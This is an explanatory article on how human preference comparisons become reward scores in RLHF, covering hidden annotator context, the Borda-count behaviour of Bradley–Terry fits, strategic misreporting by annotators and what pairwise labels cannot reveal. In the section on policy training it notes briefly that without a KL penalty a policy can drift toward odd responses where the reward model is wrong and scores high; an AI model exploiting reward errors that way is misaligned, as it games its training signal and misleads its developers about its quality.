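# Hidden context and position effects in learning from human preferences

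## How a human choice becomes a reward score, and what is left out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output instead of a measure of success written by a programmer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it in the later stages of training. The judgments are usually comparisons, in which someone reads two responses to the same request and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that comparisons are practical because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

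One procedure fits a scoring function to thousands of these choices, and a second trains the system to produce responses that score well. But each choice also depended on circumstances the dataset doesn't record, such as who was choosing, what they wanted, how they understood the instructions and which response came first on the screen. The single score each response receives includes the effects of all these circumstances.

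### From one comparison to a trained policy

Liu and colleagues discuss an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks whether the system knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that it is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions can change and the latest sources are worth checking. The annotator, the person (or in some projects the model) who labels the preferred answer, picks GPT-4's. The training set then contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice, which could have been the right name, the fuller sentence or the note of caution.

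Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the standard pipeline to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, which are good answers written by people, for about 13,000 prompts. Annotators then ranked four to nine responses at a time for about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y), that is higher for responses people prefer.

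Fitting r requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the log-odds of choosing response A over response B equal the difference between their scores:

P(A over B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average log-loss:

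loss = −log P(preferred over rejected | x)

At a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator picked the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when they picked the other. Suppose 73 annotators out of 100 choose A and 27 choose B. The best gap for that pair alone is then almost exactly 1, because a larger gap would raise the loss on the 27 by more than it would lower the loss on the 73. So for a single pair, the fitted gap is the vote share on a different scale.

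Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons fix only the differences between scores. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, giving their human demonstrations a mean score of 0. The differences predict how often annotators will pick the higher-scoring response, and this can be tested. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) plotted how often that response won at each size of gap and compared the results with the curve above. A reward model fitted only to comparisons of helpfulness tracked the curve very closely. One fitted to comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, meaning that annotators picked the higher-scoring response a little more often than the gap implied.

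The last step trains the policy, the model that produces the responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the reference is normally the model as it stood after the demonstration stage. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it. Without that price the policy can drift towards odd responses on which the reward model is wrong and the score is high.

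Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that, under this objective, the reward for a response equals β times the log of the ratio between the best policy's probability for that response and the reference policy's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting two scores for the same prompt cancels that term, so direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry log-loss and trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. As Liu and colleagues point out, DPO keeps the same assumption about how people choose. It also uses the same bare comparisons.

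### Hidden context

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the two scores, which depend only on the prompt and the responses. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, so a comparison has the same odds whoever makes it. Hadfield-Menell (2023), in the research talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, uses summarization as an example. The method treats preferences as depending only on the quality of the summary, but they might also depend on many things about the annotators that never reach the reward model.

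Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, introduced the term "hidden context", and a notation, for anything that affects a preference label but is not among the inputs of the model that learns from it. What counts as hidden therefore depends on the model. An annotator's income is hidden context for a reward model that reads only prompts and responses, but not if a developer adds it as an input.

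In their notation a is an option (for a chatbot, a response to a prompt), z is the hidden context, and u(a, z) is the utility of the option in that context: how good it is for this annotator, by this criterion, on this occasion. Contexts occur with frequencies given by a distribution D_z. Once z is fixed, the choice is settled too. The annotator takes the option with the higher utility, and a tie counts as half a choice for each. The dataset lacks z, so what it shows is an average:

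p(a, b) = average over z ~ D_z of O(a, b, z)

where O is 1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z), ½ if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise.

Their illustration is a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Say that 80% of the customers are high-income and would all sooner read something else, while the other 20% all want the information. The probability of choosing the other content is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and for this one pair the Bradley–Terry fit gives a score gap of log(0.8 / 0.2), about 1.39, against mentioning the grant. Nobody in the example is in any doubt. Yet the fitted scores are exactly those of a single wavering person who leans four to one against the grant. And since O registers only which utility is larger, p would be the same whether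 the low-income students needed the information desperately or found it mildly interesting. (With many options, the fitted scores rank them by these averages, a rule known as the Borda count.)

### Where it comes from

Siththaranjan and colleagues name four sources of hidden context. The simplest is a fact that the annotator can observe and the model cannot, such as the date. An annotator may prefer stew to salad for dinner in January and the reverse in July, and without the date the two labels contradict each other. The missing fact can also be something that the user of the trained system knows and the annotator does not. The InstructGPT annotators mostly judged prompts that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that annotators could misjudge what a user intended. The label then depends on the annotator's guess about the user's intent, which the model cannot observe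 either.

Hidden context also arises when a dataset mixes labelling criteria. The core of Anthropic's dataset has 44,000 comparisons in which workers picked the more helpful response and 42,000 in which they picked the more harmful one, from conversations meant to provoke harm. If a prompt asks how to get into a locked car, step-by-step instructions win on helpfulness, but a refusal may win on harmlessness. The same pair of responses can therefore carry opposite labels once the two sets are pooled without recording which question the workers were asked. Workers given the same instruction can also apply different criteria. Anthropic largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" means, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes that the word may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and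 actionable to a third.

Annotators also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that had previously been public only in aggregated form. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. One prompt, for example, asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and which is better depends on how much a person wants to read. The researchers judged that differing tastes in length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. They agreed with one another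 only moderately about these causes, so the exact shares are uncertain. Even so, differing tastes in length were a more common cause than errors in MultiPref, and probably in HelpSteer2.

The remaining source, noise and irrationality, stretches the definition furthest. Siththaranjan and colleagues let z include a random error that the annotator adds to the true utility of each option before comparing them. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this is the Thurstone–Mosteller model of noisy choice. People do contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found one PRISM annotator who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent responses about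 25% of the time across four language tasks.

In one dataset, such errors did not cancel out over many labels. Ghafouri and colleagues studied 100 people who rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100, and the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. These results count against treating inconsistency as symmetric noise around a shared opinion. They do not show that the stricter verdicts are right, and the researchers leave open whether a reward model fitted to the filtered labels would be any better.

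Liu and colleagues describe a common fix that gives each annotator a reliability parameter, which multiplies the score gap. At a gap of 1, an annotator with reliability 2 picks the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, and one with reliability 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. This works for annotators who follow the same ranking with different degrees of care, but a positive parameter cannot represent two careful annotators with opposite preferences.

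### Context from the person, the task and the screen

When deciding what to do about hidden context, it helps to know whether it stays with the person, changes with the task, or comes from the labelling screen. Xu and Jurgens similarly sort the causes of disagreement into annotator, data and task factors, although their task factors include both the instructions and the interface.

Context that stays with a person includes tastes, values, expertise and circumstances such as income. Someone who likes short answers on Monday will probably like them on Thursday, so one choice helps predict the next. Xu and Jurgens report good evidence for such stable individual differences. They also warn against inferring them from demographic groups, because group membership explains a good deal in judgments of toxicity but much less in tasks such as rating word similarity.

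The same person's preferences can reverse when the context changes with the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a cautious answer, which people may want in a safety-critical setting and dislike in casual conversation. This kind of context also includes the labelling criterion and whatever the prompt leaves open. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, two models were told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One described itself as a server, and the other printed a command prompt and waited. Both are fair readings of the request, so the annotator had to fill in what it left unspecified.

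The order of the options, the rating scale, the screen layout and tiredness after a long session also affect how people label responses. Survey researchers have long known that respondents may favour whatever comes first or last, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends randomizing the order as standard practice. Models that serve as annotators have the same weakness. In an experiment in *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), moving the response that humans had chosen from first to second place raised the model's agreement with the humans from 63.03% to 69.30%. The notation of Siththaranjan and colleagues leaves out order effects because they assume that the order of presentation does not matter.

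These kinds of context differ in whether they still exist when the system is in use. Users still have their own tastes and tasks. A system with information about the sort of person and task behind each label could serve similar users better, so averaging that information away is a loss. Users normally don't see the labelling screen, though. Someone who receives a single reply can't be swayed by its position, so a reward model that favours the second position has picked up an effect of the annotation software.

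This division is a rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions. Some personal habits are not worth keeping. Anthropic's workers, for example, often preferred responses with broken web links, presumably because they did not click on them. Conversely, Xu and Jurgens note that some interfaces reveal real ambiguity that a stricter layout would suppress. The hardest cases look like differences of taste but come from faults in the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues think personalization may be appropriate when annotators disagree because their values differ, but the question needs fixing when they disagree because they read "helpful" differently. Repeating a comparison or swapping the order of the responses exposes annotators whose choices depend on how the responses are presented, but not those who consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative". To detect the latter, Ghafouri and colleagues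 recommend comparing patterns of answers across groups or interviewing annotators about what they thought the question meant.

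## What a single reward score learns from mixed preferences

Suppose a developer takes one prompt with a fixed set of possible responses, pools the comparisons of many annotators, and fits one Bradley–Terry score to each response. Under idealized conditions, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count. The Borda count of an option a is its average probability of winning against the other options:

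B(a) = average of p(a, c) over all other options c

Here p(a, c) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator picks a over c. A response that wins 90% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with another has a Borda count of 0.6. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century, in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower.

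Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the theorem for preference data with hidden context, but its central equation is older. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Zermelo and several people who rediscovered the equation assumed that a single Bradley–Terry model had produced the data. The theorem describes the fit when that assumption fails, as it usually does with hidden context.

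### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The proof makes three idealized assumptions. First, the data are unlimited, so the observed vote shares equal the true probabilities. Second, annotators see every pair equally often. Third, the fitting procedure can change each option's score without changing any other.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty to the loss, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared scores. Without it, an option that won every comparison would have no best score, because raising its score would always lower the loss. The penalty also guarantees that exactly one set of scores minimizes the loss.

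At that minimum, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss flat. Write r(a) for the score of option a and σ(t) for 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the Bradley–Terry curve. Raising r(a) slightly changes the log-loss on the pair a, c at the rate σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c), which is the predicted win probability minus the actual one. Adding up these rates over all rivals, including the penalty, and setting the total to zero gives

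k × r(a) + sum over c ≠ a of [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0

where k is λ times the number of distinct pairs. If the penalty is negligible, this means that each option's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. The individual predictions can still be wrong, as long as the errors cancel.

Now move the actual wins to the other side. With m options, they add up to (m − 1) × B(a). Adding ½ to both sides, which is what an option would score against itself, gives

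(m − 1) × B(a) + ½ = G(r(a)), where G(t) = k × t + sum over all options c of σ(t − r(c))

The function G is the same for every option and always rises with t, so one option has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of the proof without the penalty. The theorem determines the order of the scores but gives no simple rule for the gaps between them.

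Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the prediction on artificial data, with numbers from 0 to 1 as the options. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. Expected utility therefore rises steadily over the whole range. The Borda count, however, drops from about 0.9 to about 0.45 at 0.8, because options above that point lose to every option below 0.8 when their utility is zero. The scores from standard preference learning closely matched the Borda count and differed from expected utility.

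### Strong needs and weak preferences

The college-admissions chatbot described earlier shows why the difference matters. Say that 80% of the students get a utility of 1 from essay tips and 0 from information about the Pell Grant. The other 20% get 0 from the tips and 10 from the grant information. The expected utilities are:

- essay tips: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- grant information: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.0

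By this measure the chatbot should talk about the grant, as it should whenever the low-income students value the information at more than 4. But whatever that value is, the Borda counts are 0.8 for the tips and 0.2 for the grant, and the fitted score is still higher for the tips by ln 4, the gap worked out earlier.

Policy training can turn this gap into near-silence about the grant. The best policy under the KL-penalized objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. A gap of ln 4 therefore multiplies the odds of essay tips by 4^(1/β). If the reference model gave both responses equally often, the trained policy would give tips 80% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the odds would be about a million to one. (DPO produces the same ordering, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.)

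### When every majority is right and the fit is still wrong

It would be natural to blame the students' majority, which prefers the option with the lower expected utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fit can fail even when the majority favours the option with the higher expected utility in every pair. Here is a case with three options and three groups of annotators, whose utilities are in the middle columns:

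| Option | 50% of annotators | 5% | 45% | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.55 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.453 | 0.25 |

Expected utility and majority preference both rank the options a, b, c, from best to worst. Among annotators, 55% prefer a to b, 55% prefer a to c, and 95% prefer b to c. Yet b has the highest Borda count, because it is preferred 70% of the time on average (45% against a and 95% against c), while a is preferred 55% of the time.

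Solving the equations without a penalty puts b ahead of a by 0.44 and a ahead of c by 0.89. These scores predict that 61% of annotators will choose b over a, when only 45% do. The mismatch arises because there are only two independent score gaps to fit three vote shares. Annotators favour a over b in the direct comparison, but b beats c by a far larger margin, which pushes b's score above a's. The fitted scores overstate b's share against a by 16 points and understate its share against c by the same amount, so the two errors cancel, as the equation requires.

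In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the user described by such scores "mythical". In this example, no annotator belongs to a group that is 61% likely to prefer b to a. Siththaranjan and colleagues use different expected utilities in their own proof (6, 2.8 and 2), but the Borda count also puts the second option first there.

Only 5% of the annotators rank b last, compared with 45% for a, which is a reason to choose b. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and a developer sometimes wants that from a single response for everyone. In this case, though, the 45% who rank a last lose almost nothing by getting it.

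The same tendency can favour a response that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values them at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium summary, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count. It wins just over 50% of its comparisons with each of the others if each reader chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, and two-thirds if readers always pick the summary they prefer.

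Developers sometimes collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting scores to these majority labels leads to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise majorities they win. In the three-option case, option a now ranks first, with two wins to option b's one. But keeping only the majority choice makes matters worse for the low-income students, because it discards their 20% of the vote before the fitting starts.

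### Which rivals a response meets

The assumption that annotators see all pairs equally often rarely holds for language models, because the responses being compared usually come from a model that produces some answers far more often than others. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the proof still works, but the Borda count becomes a weighted average in which each rival response counts in proportion to how often it appears.

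In the three-option case, suppose a and b are equally common. Then b ranks first only if c makes up more than one-ninth of the draws. Below that share, a ranks first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two types of user in which raising the frequency of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More labels don't prevent the reversal, which happens even with unlimited data.

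They also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided the respondents by political leaning and estimated how much each group favoured each of the four answers. The average of these estimates ranked "not at all likely" first. The Borda count with equal sampling ranked the neighbouring answer first, although every group ranked it second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the Borda winner. Because the estimates rest on an assumed model of choice and the researchers selected the question, the result shows that such reversals can occur with realistic opinions, but not how common they are.

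Paraphrases cause a related problem. Suppose the model that generates the responses produces option a in eight wordings, which annotators like equally, and b and c in one wording each. If all ten are equally likely to appear, c makes up only a tenth of the draws, and a moves ahead of b. A reward can thus depend on how many ways a model phrases an answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who give less weight to responses that resemble many others. The remedy requires a measure of how similar two responses are, and its guarantee depends on the quality of that measure.

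When the two options in a pair are not drawn independently, as when strong candidates are mostly compared with each other, each option has its own set of weights. There is then no common function G, and the scores need not follow even a weighted Borda count. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to people's votes between anonymous language models and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Their analysis suggests that its ranking may be very sensitive to which models are compared with each other. They also show that, when one score per option cannot fit all the vote shares, fitting the scores more closely to common pairs makes them less accurate on rarely compared ones.

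### Scores that share parameters

Free scores are the least realistic of the three idealizations. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every response to every prompt, which lets it score responses that no annotator has seen. But sharing parameters also means the fit can reverse a unanimous preference. This can't happen with free scores and evenly sampled pairs, because if every annotator ranks a above b, then a wins their direct comparison and does at least as well as b against every third option, so a has the higher Borda count.

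Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that a fitted score can contradict a unanimous preference when it is a weighted sum of fixed features. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of others. A crude illustration is a score that depends only on length. If annotators mostly prefer short responses, the fitted score falls with length everywhere, even for the one pair where everybody prefers the slightly longer response. The published result is less obvious, but its cause is similar. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the comparisons with the largest effect on the loss can outweigh a unanimous one.

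Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that the failure also occurs in richer kinds of reward model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also reports a partial solution: their reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can enforce both respect for unanimous preferences and consistency with pairwise majorities. For ordinary reward models, the Borda theorem is best read as a description of what the loss favors, since shared parameters can introduce additional errors.

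### When the fit agrees with expected utility

Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. An option's utility can be written as its expected utility plus a deviation caused by the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank options by expected utility if these deviations are independent across options and have the same distribution for each. They also assume that the possible differences between two deviations have no gaps around zero, which is true of normal and uniform deviations.

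Suppose a has a higher expected utility than b. Against any third option, a wins at least as often as b does, because deviations from expected utility have the same distribution for both. In the direct comparison, a wins more than half the time, because the deviations are equally likely to favour either option. So a has the higher Borda count.

These conditions suit random slips, such as those of an annotator who misjudges every response by a similar amount, but not the college example. The deviation for grant information is −2 for most students and +8 for the rest, while the deviation for essay tips is +0.2 for most students and −0.8 for the rest. The two deviations have different distributions, and they are not independent because the same student's income determines both.

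Unequal noise can put responses in the wrong order even without such links. Suppose the deviations are independent and normally distributed. Option a has an expected utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, option b has 0.9 and 0.1, and option c has 0 and 0.1. Then a beats b 51% of the time and beats c 63% of the time, while b beats c almost always. The Borda counts are about 0.57 for a and 0.74 for b. A response that divides opinion can therefore score below one that people agree about, even when the first has higher average utility.

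### Ranks in place of utilities

Another result of Siththaranjan and colleagues explains all these examples at once. The Borda count is the average, over hidden contexts, of an option's rank within each context:

B(a) = average over z ~ D_z of F(a, z)

where F(a, z) is the share of the other options that a beats in context z, with ties counting as half. (They state it using the cumulative distribution of utilities, and count the option itself as a tie, which leaves the order unchanged.) It follows from swapping two averages. One can first average over annotators for each rival and then over rivals, or first over rivals for each annotator and then over annotators. Expected utility is the same kind of average, but of u(a, z) itself instead of the rank.

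In the three-option table, the first two groups' utilities already equal their ranks (1 for the best option, 0.5 for the next and 0 for the last), so only the third group's change. They go from 1, 0.95 and 0.9 to 1, 0.5 and 0, which increases the group's slight preference for b over a from 0.1 to 1 and moves b into first place.

With many options, ranks also compress strong preferences. Suppose one person's utilities for responses follow a bell curve. Moving a response from the average to one standard deviation above it raises its rank from 50% to 84%. Moving it from two standard deviations above the average to three adds the same utility but raises its rank only from 97.7% to 99.9%.

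This compression hurts the low-income students, but it also limits the influence of people with the most extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be quite dangerous. Suppose 1% of annotators value a response that promotes their cause at 1,000, everyone else values it at −1, and all of them value a neutral response at 0. The expected utility of promoting the cause is about 9, so a system that maximized expected utility would promote it. Its Borda count against the neutral response is only 0.01, so a system that maximized Borda count would choose the neutral response.

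In the comparisons, these enthusiasts look just like students who need money for college, because both groups are minorities that choose the other response. Whether it is wise to discount such minorities depends on whether strong preferences in a given setting usually reflect strong needs. The example also assumes that one person's utility of 10 and another's utility of 1 are on the same scale, which is hard to establish. Ranks avoid this problem by giving everyone the same range.

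But ranks also inflate the preferences of people who hardly care, as in the third group above, and the danger from extreme minorities doesn't justify that. Capping very large utilities while leaving small differences small would protect against extremists without inflating weak preferences. However, this would require knowing the utilities, and comparisons alone cannot in general recover even their averages.

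### The incentive to misreport

Annotators who know how labels determine the scores can sometimes gain by giving false ones. Suppose 100 annotators have the preferences in the table and each does an equal share of the comparisons. If all label honestly, b comes first. The 50 who rank the options a, b, c want a to win, but they already choose a whenever it appears, so they can raise its rank only by choosing c over b. If 31 of them do this, b's share against c falls from 95% to 64% and its Borda count falls from 0.70 to 0.545, just below a's 0.55. Option a then comes first, and each of the 31 gets a utility of 1 instead of 0.5.

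Suppose all 50 now choose c over b. The 45 annotators who like b best can no longer get it by labelling honestly, but they slightly prefer c to a, so they can retaliate by also choosing c over b. If they do, c wins every comparison with b and its Borda count rises to 0.725. Option c then comes first, although it has the lowest expected utility and 95 of the 100 annotators actually prefer b.

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count is vulnerable to such tactics, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that standard preference learning has the same weakness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors could also influence the result by providing some comparisons rather than others, since each rival's weight depends on how often it appears.

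How much this matters in practice is uncertain. If scores are free and 100 annotators share the work equally, one of them can change any Borda count by at most one percentage point, so manipulation usually needs many people or a close contest to succeed. Paid annotators may also have little stake in the result and little idea of what their colleagues will choose. An organized group would find it easier to influence a service that learns from its own users' votes.

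Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some other methods are more vulnerable to strategic annotators. They studied a method designed to maximize the annotators' average welfare, assuming that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the worst case, one strategic annotator could make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by reporting an exaggerated preference about a feature nobody actually cared about. Under a pooled Borda count, the same annotator could exaggerate only up to their share of the votes.

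They also proved that if a method is strategyproof, meaning that no annotator can ever gain by misreporting, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Following one voter does badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and choosing between two fixed options does badly when both are poor.

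Their alternative gives only approximate protection against misreporting. It estimates each annotator's feature weights separately and takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for estimation error. An annotator whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. The guarantee holds only if policies can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. If the comparisons also cover the possible policies well enough, the gain from misreporting shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator. The method requires a record of which annotator gave each label, so it can't be used on a dataset of anonymously pooled labels.

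## What pairwise labels cannot reveal

Suppose 100 anonymous annotators each compare the same two responses once, and 50 choose each response. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the responses equal scores, but at least three different populations could have produced this split. The annotators may all be indifferent and pick at random because the form requires an answer. They may all be noisy judges, whose choice depends on which sentence they happened to notice and could just as easily be different tomorrow. Or they may be two groups of 50 with firm, opposite preferences.

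A developer should treat these cases differently. If everyone is indifferent, either response will do. If the judges are noisy, more time or clearer instructions might bring out a real difference in quality. If there are two camps, any single response disappoints half the users, and the system could serve people better by finding out which camp each user belongs to. More labels of the same kind wouldn't show the developer which case applies, because the split would stay at 50/50 in all three.

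### Two populations with identical comparisons

Adding a third response doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose two populations of annotators rank responses a, b and c without hesitation. In the first, a sixth of the people hold each of the six possible rankings. In the second, half rank them a, b, c from best to worst, and the other half rank them c, b, a.

For any pair of responses, three of the six rankings favour one and three favour the other, so the first population splits evenly on every pair. The second does too, because its two halves disagree on every pair. In both populations, therefore, every Borda count is 0.5 and all three fitted scores are equal.

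Full rankings distinguish the two populations. A third of the first population ranks response b first, while everyone in the second ranks it in the middle. A developer who wants to offer all users their favourite needs all three responses for the first population but can drop b for the second. A developer who wants a single response that nobody ranks last can choose b for the second population, but has no such option for the first.

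It would also help to know which comparisons came from the same person, but a dataset of unlinked labels doesn't contain this information. In the second population, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, while in the first, only a third of those who prefer a to b do.

### Why expected utility is out of reach

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover even the order of the options' expected utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many it receives. The proof needs only two options and two hidden contexts, each of which occurs half the time. Option a always has a utility of 0. The utility of b depends on the context, and there are two possible worlds:

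| | Utility of b in context 1 | Utility of b in context 2 | Expected utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| World 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

In both worlds, annotators choose b in context 1 and a in context 2, so the labels split 50/50. But b is better on average in World 1, and a is better on average in World 2. An algorithm that returns the same scores for the same data must get the order wrong in at least one world. A randomized algorithm that puts b first with probability q is right with probability q in World 1 and at most 1 − q in World 2, so in at least one world it is right no more than half the time.

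The problem also arises when the labels are split unevenly. In the college-admissions example, 80% of the labels favour essay tips no matter how much the low-income students value the grant information, even though which option is better on average depends on how much they value it.

If all annotators have the same preferences and follow the Bradley–Terry model, their vote shares carry some information about the strength of those preferences, because they choose the better option more reliably when the gap is larger. When preferences differ, the same vote share can come from populations with different expected utilities. Suppose the students choose with Bradley–Terry noise. The high-income students, who prefer the tips by 1, pick the grant information 27% of the time, and the low-income students, who prefer the grant information by 10, almost always pick it. Overall, the grant information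 gets 41.5% of the votes. It would get the same share if every student preferred the tips by 0.34. The expected utility of the grant information is 1.2 higher than that of the tips in the first population and 0.34 lower in the second.

Shirali and colleagues proved that nobody can learn the ranking of options by average reward without information about the annotators. This holds for any continuous model of noisy choice when there are at least two options and two types of user.

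Gölz and colleagues measured the possible damage with a quantity called distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. For methods that use only choices, they proved that it is at least

s/2 × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

where s describes how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. At s = 1 the bound is 1.08, and at s = 10 it is 5. More decisive annotators make the worst case worse, because someone who nearly always picks the better option gives little sign of how much better it is.

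Comparisons also cannot show how well off one person is relative to another. Suppose response a gives two types of user rewards of 4 and 1, while b gives them 2 and 2. A rule that protects the worse-off type would choose b. Now add 5 to both of the second type's rewards. No comparison changes, because each type's comparisons depend only on the gap between its own rewards, but the rule now chooses a. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) avoids depending on numbers that comparisons cannot determine. They take this as a reason to aim for the average reward, but it could equally be a reason to collect other evidence about who is badly served.

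### Rankings of three or more responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, used results from econometrics to study which kinds of labels identify a population's latent preferences. With an unlimited number of users who each supply a finite amount of data, binary comparisons are not enough, but rankings of three or more responses are, even if the rankings are incomplete. For example, the two populations described earlier could be told apart by asking each annotator only for their favourite among a, b and c.

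The limit on data per person matters because more people can't always make up for it. Suppose that in one population, half the people choose A over B 25% of the time and the other half choose it 75% of the time. In another, an eighth never choose A, an eighth always do, and the rest choose it half the time. If each person labels the pair up to three times, each pattern of answers is equally common in both populations. A fourth label per person would distinguish these two populations, but other pairs of populations would still match at four labels, and the same is true for any larger fixed number.

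Even rankings don't reveal how strong a preference is if annotators always rank responses in order of utility, because strengthening a preference without changing the order leaves every ranking the same. Recovering strength from rankings therefore requires a model of how strength affects people's mistakes. Shirali and colleagues also note that the mixture algorithm from this line of work needs additional assumptions to identify annotator types.

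Some developers already collect rankings but split them into pairs for training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A loss summed over pairs depends only on how often each response beats each of the others, so training discards the information in the rankings that could distinguish the two populations.

### Knowing who gave which label

Linking labels to annotators can also help when the aim is a single policy for everyone. DPO in effect treats the population as if everyone had the average reward gap, which we can call m. But when people's gaps differ, the share who choose A is generally not what the Bradley–Terry curve σ predicts at the average gap. Shirali and colleagues correct for this with a further term:

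P(A over B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ''(m) × V

Here σ'' is the curvature of σ, and V is the variance of the gap across annotators. They proved that minimizing a loss over anonymous labels, as most methods in practical use do, cannot give a consistent estimate of V (one that converges on the true value as the data grow).

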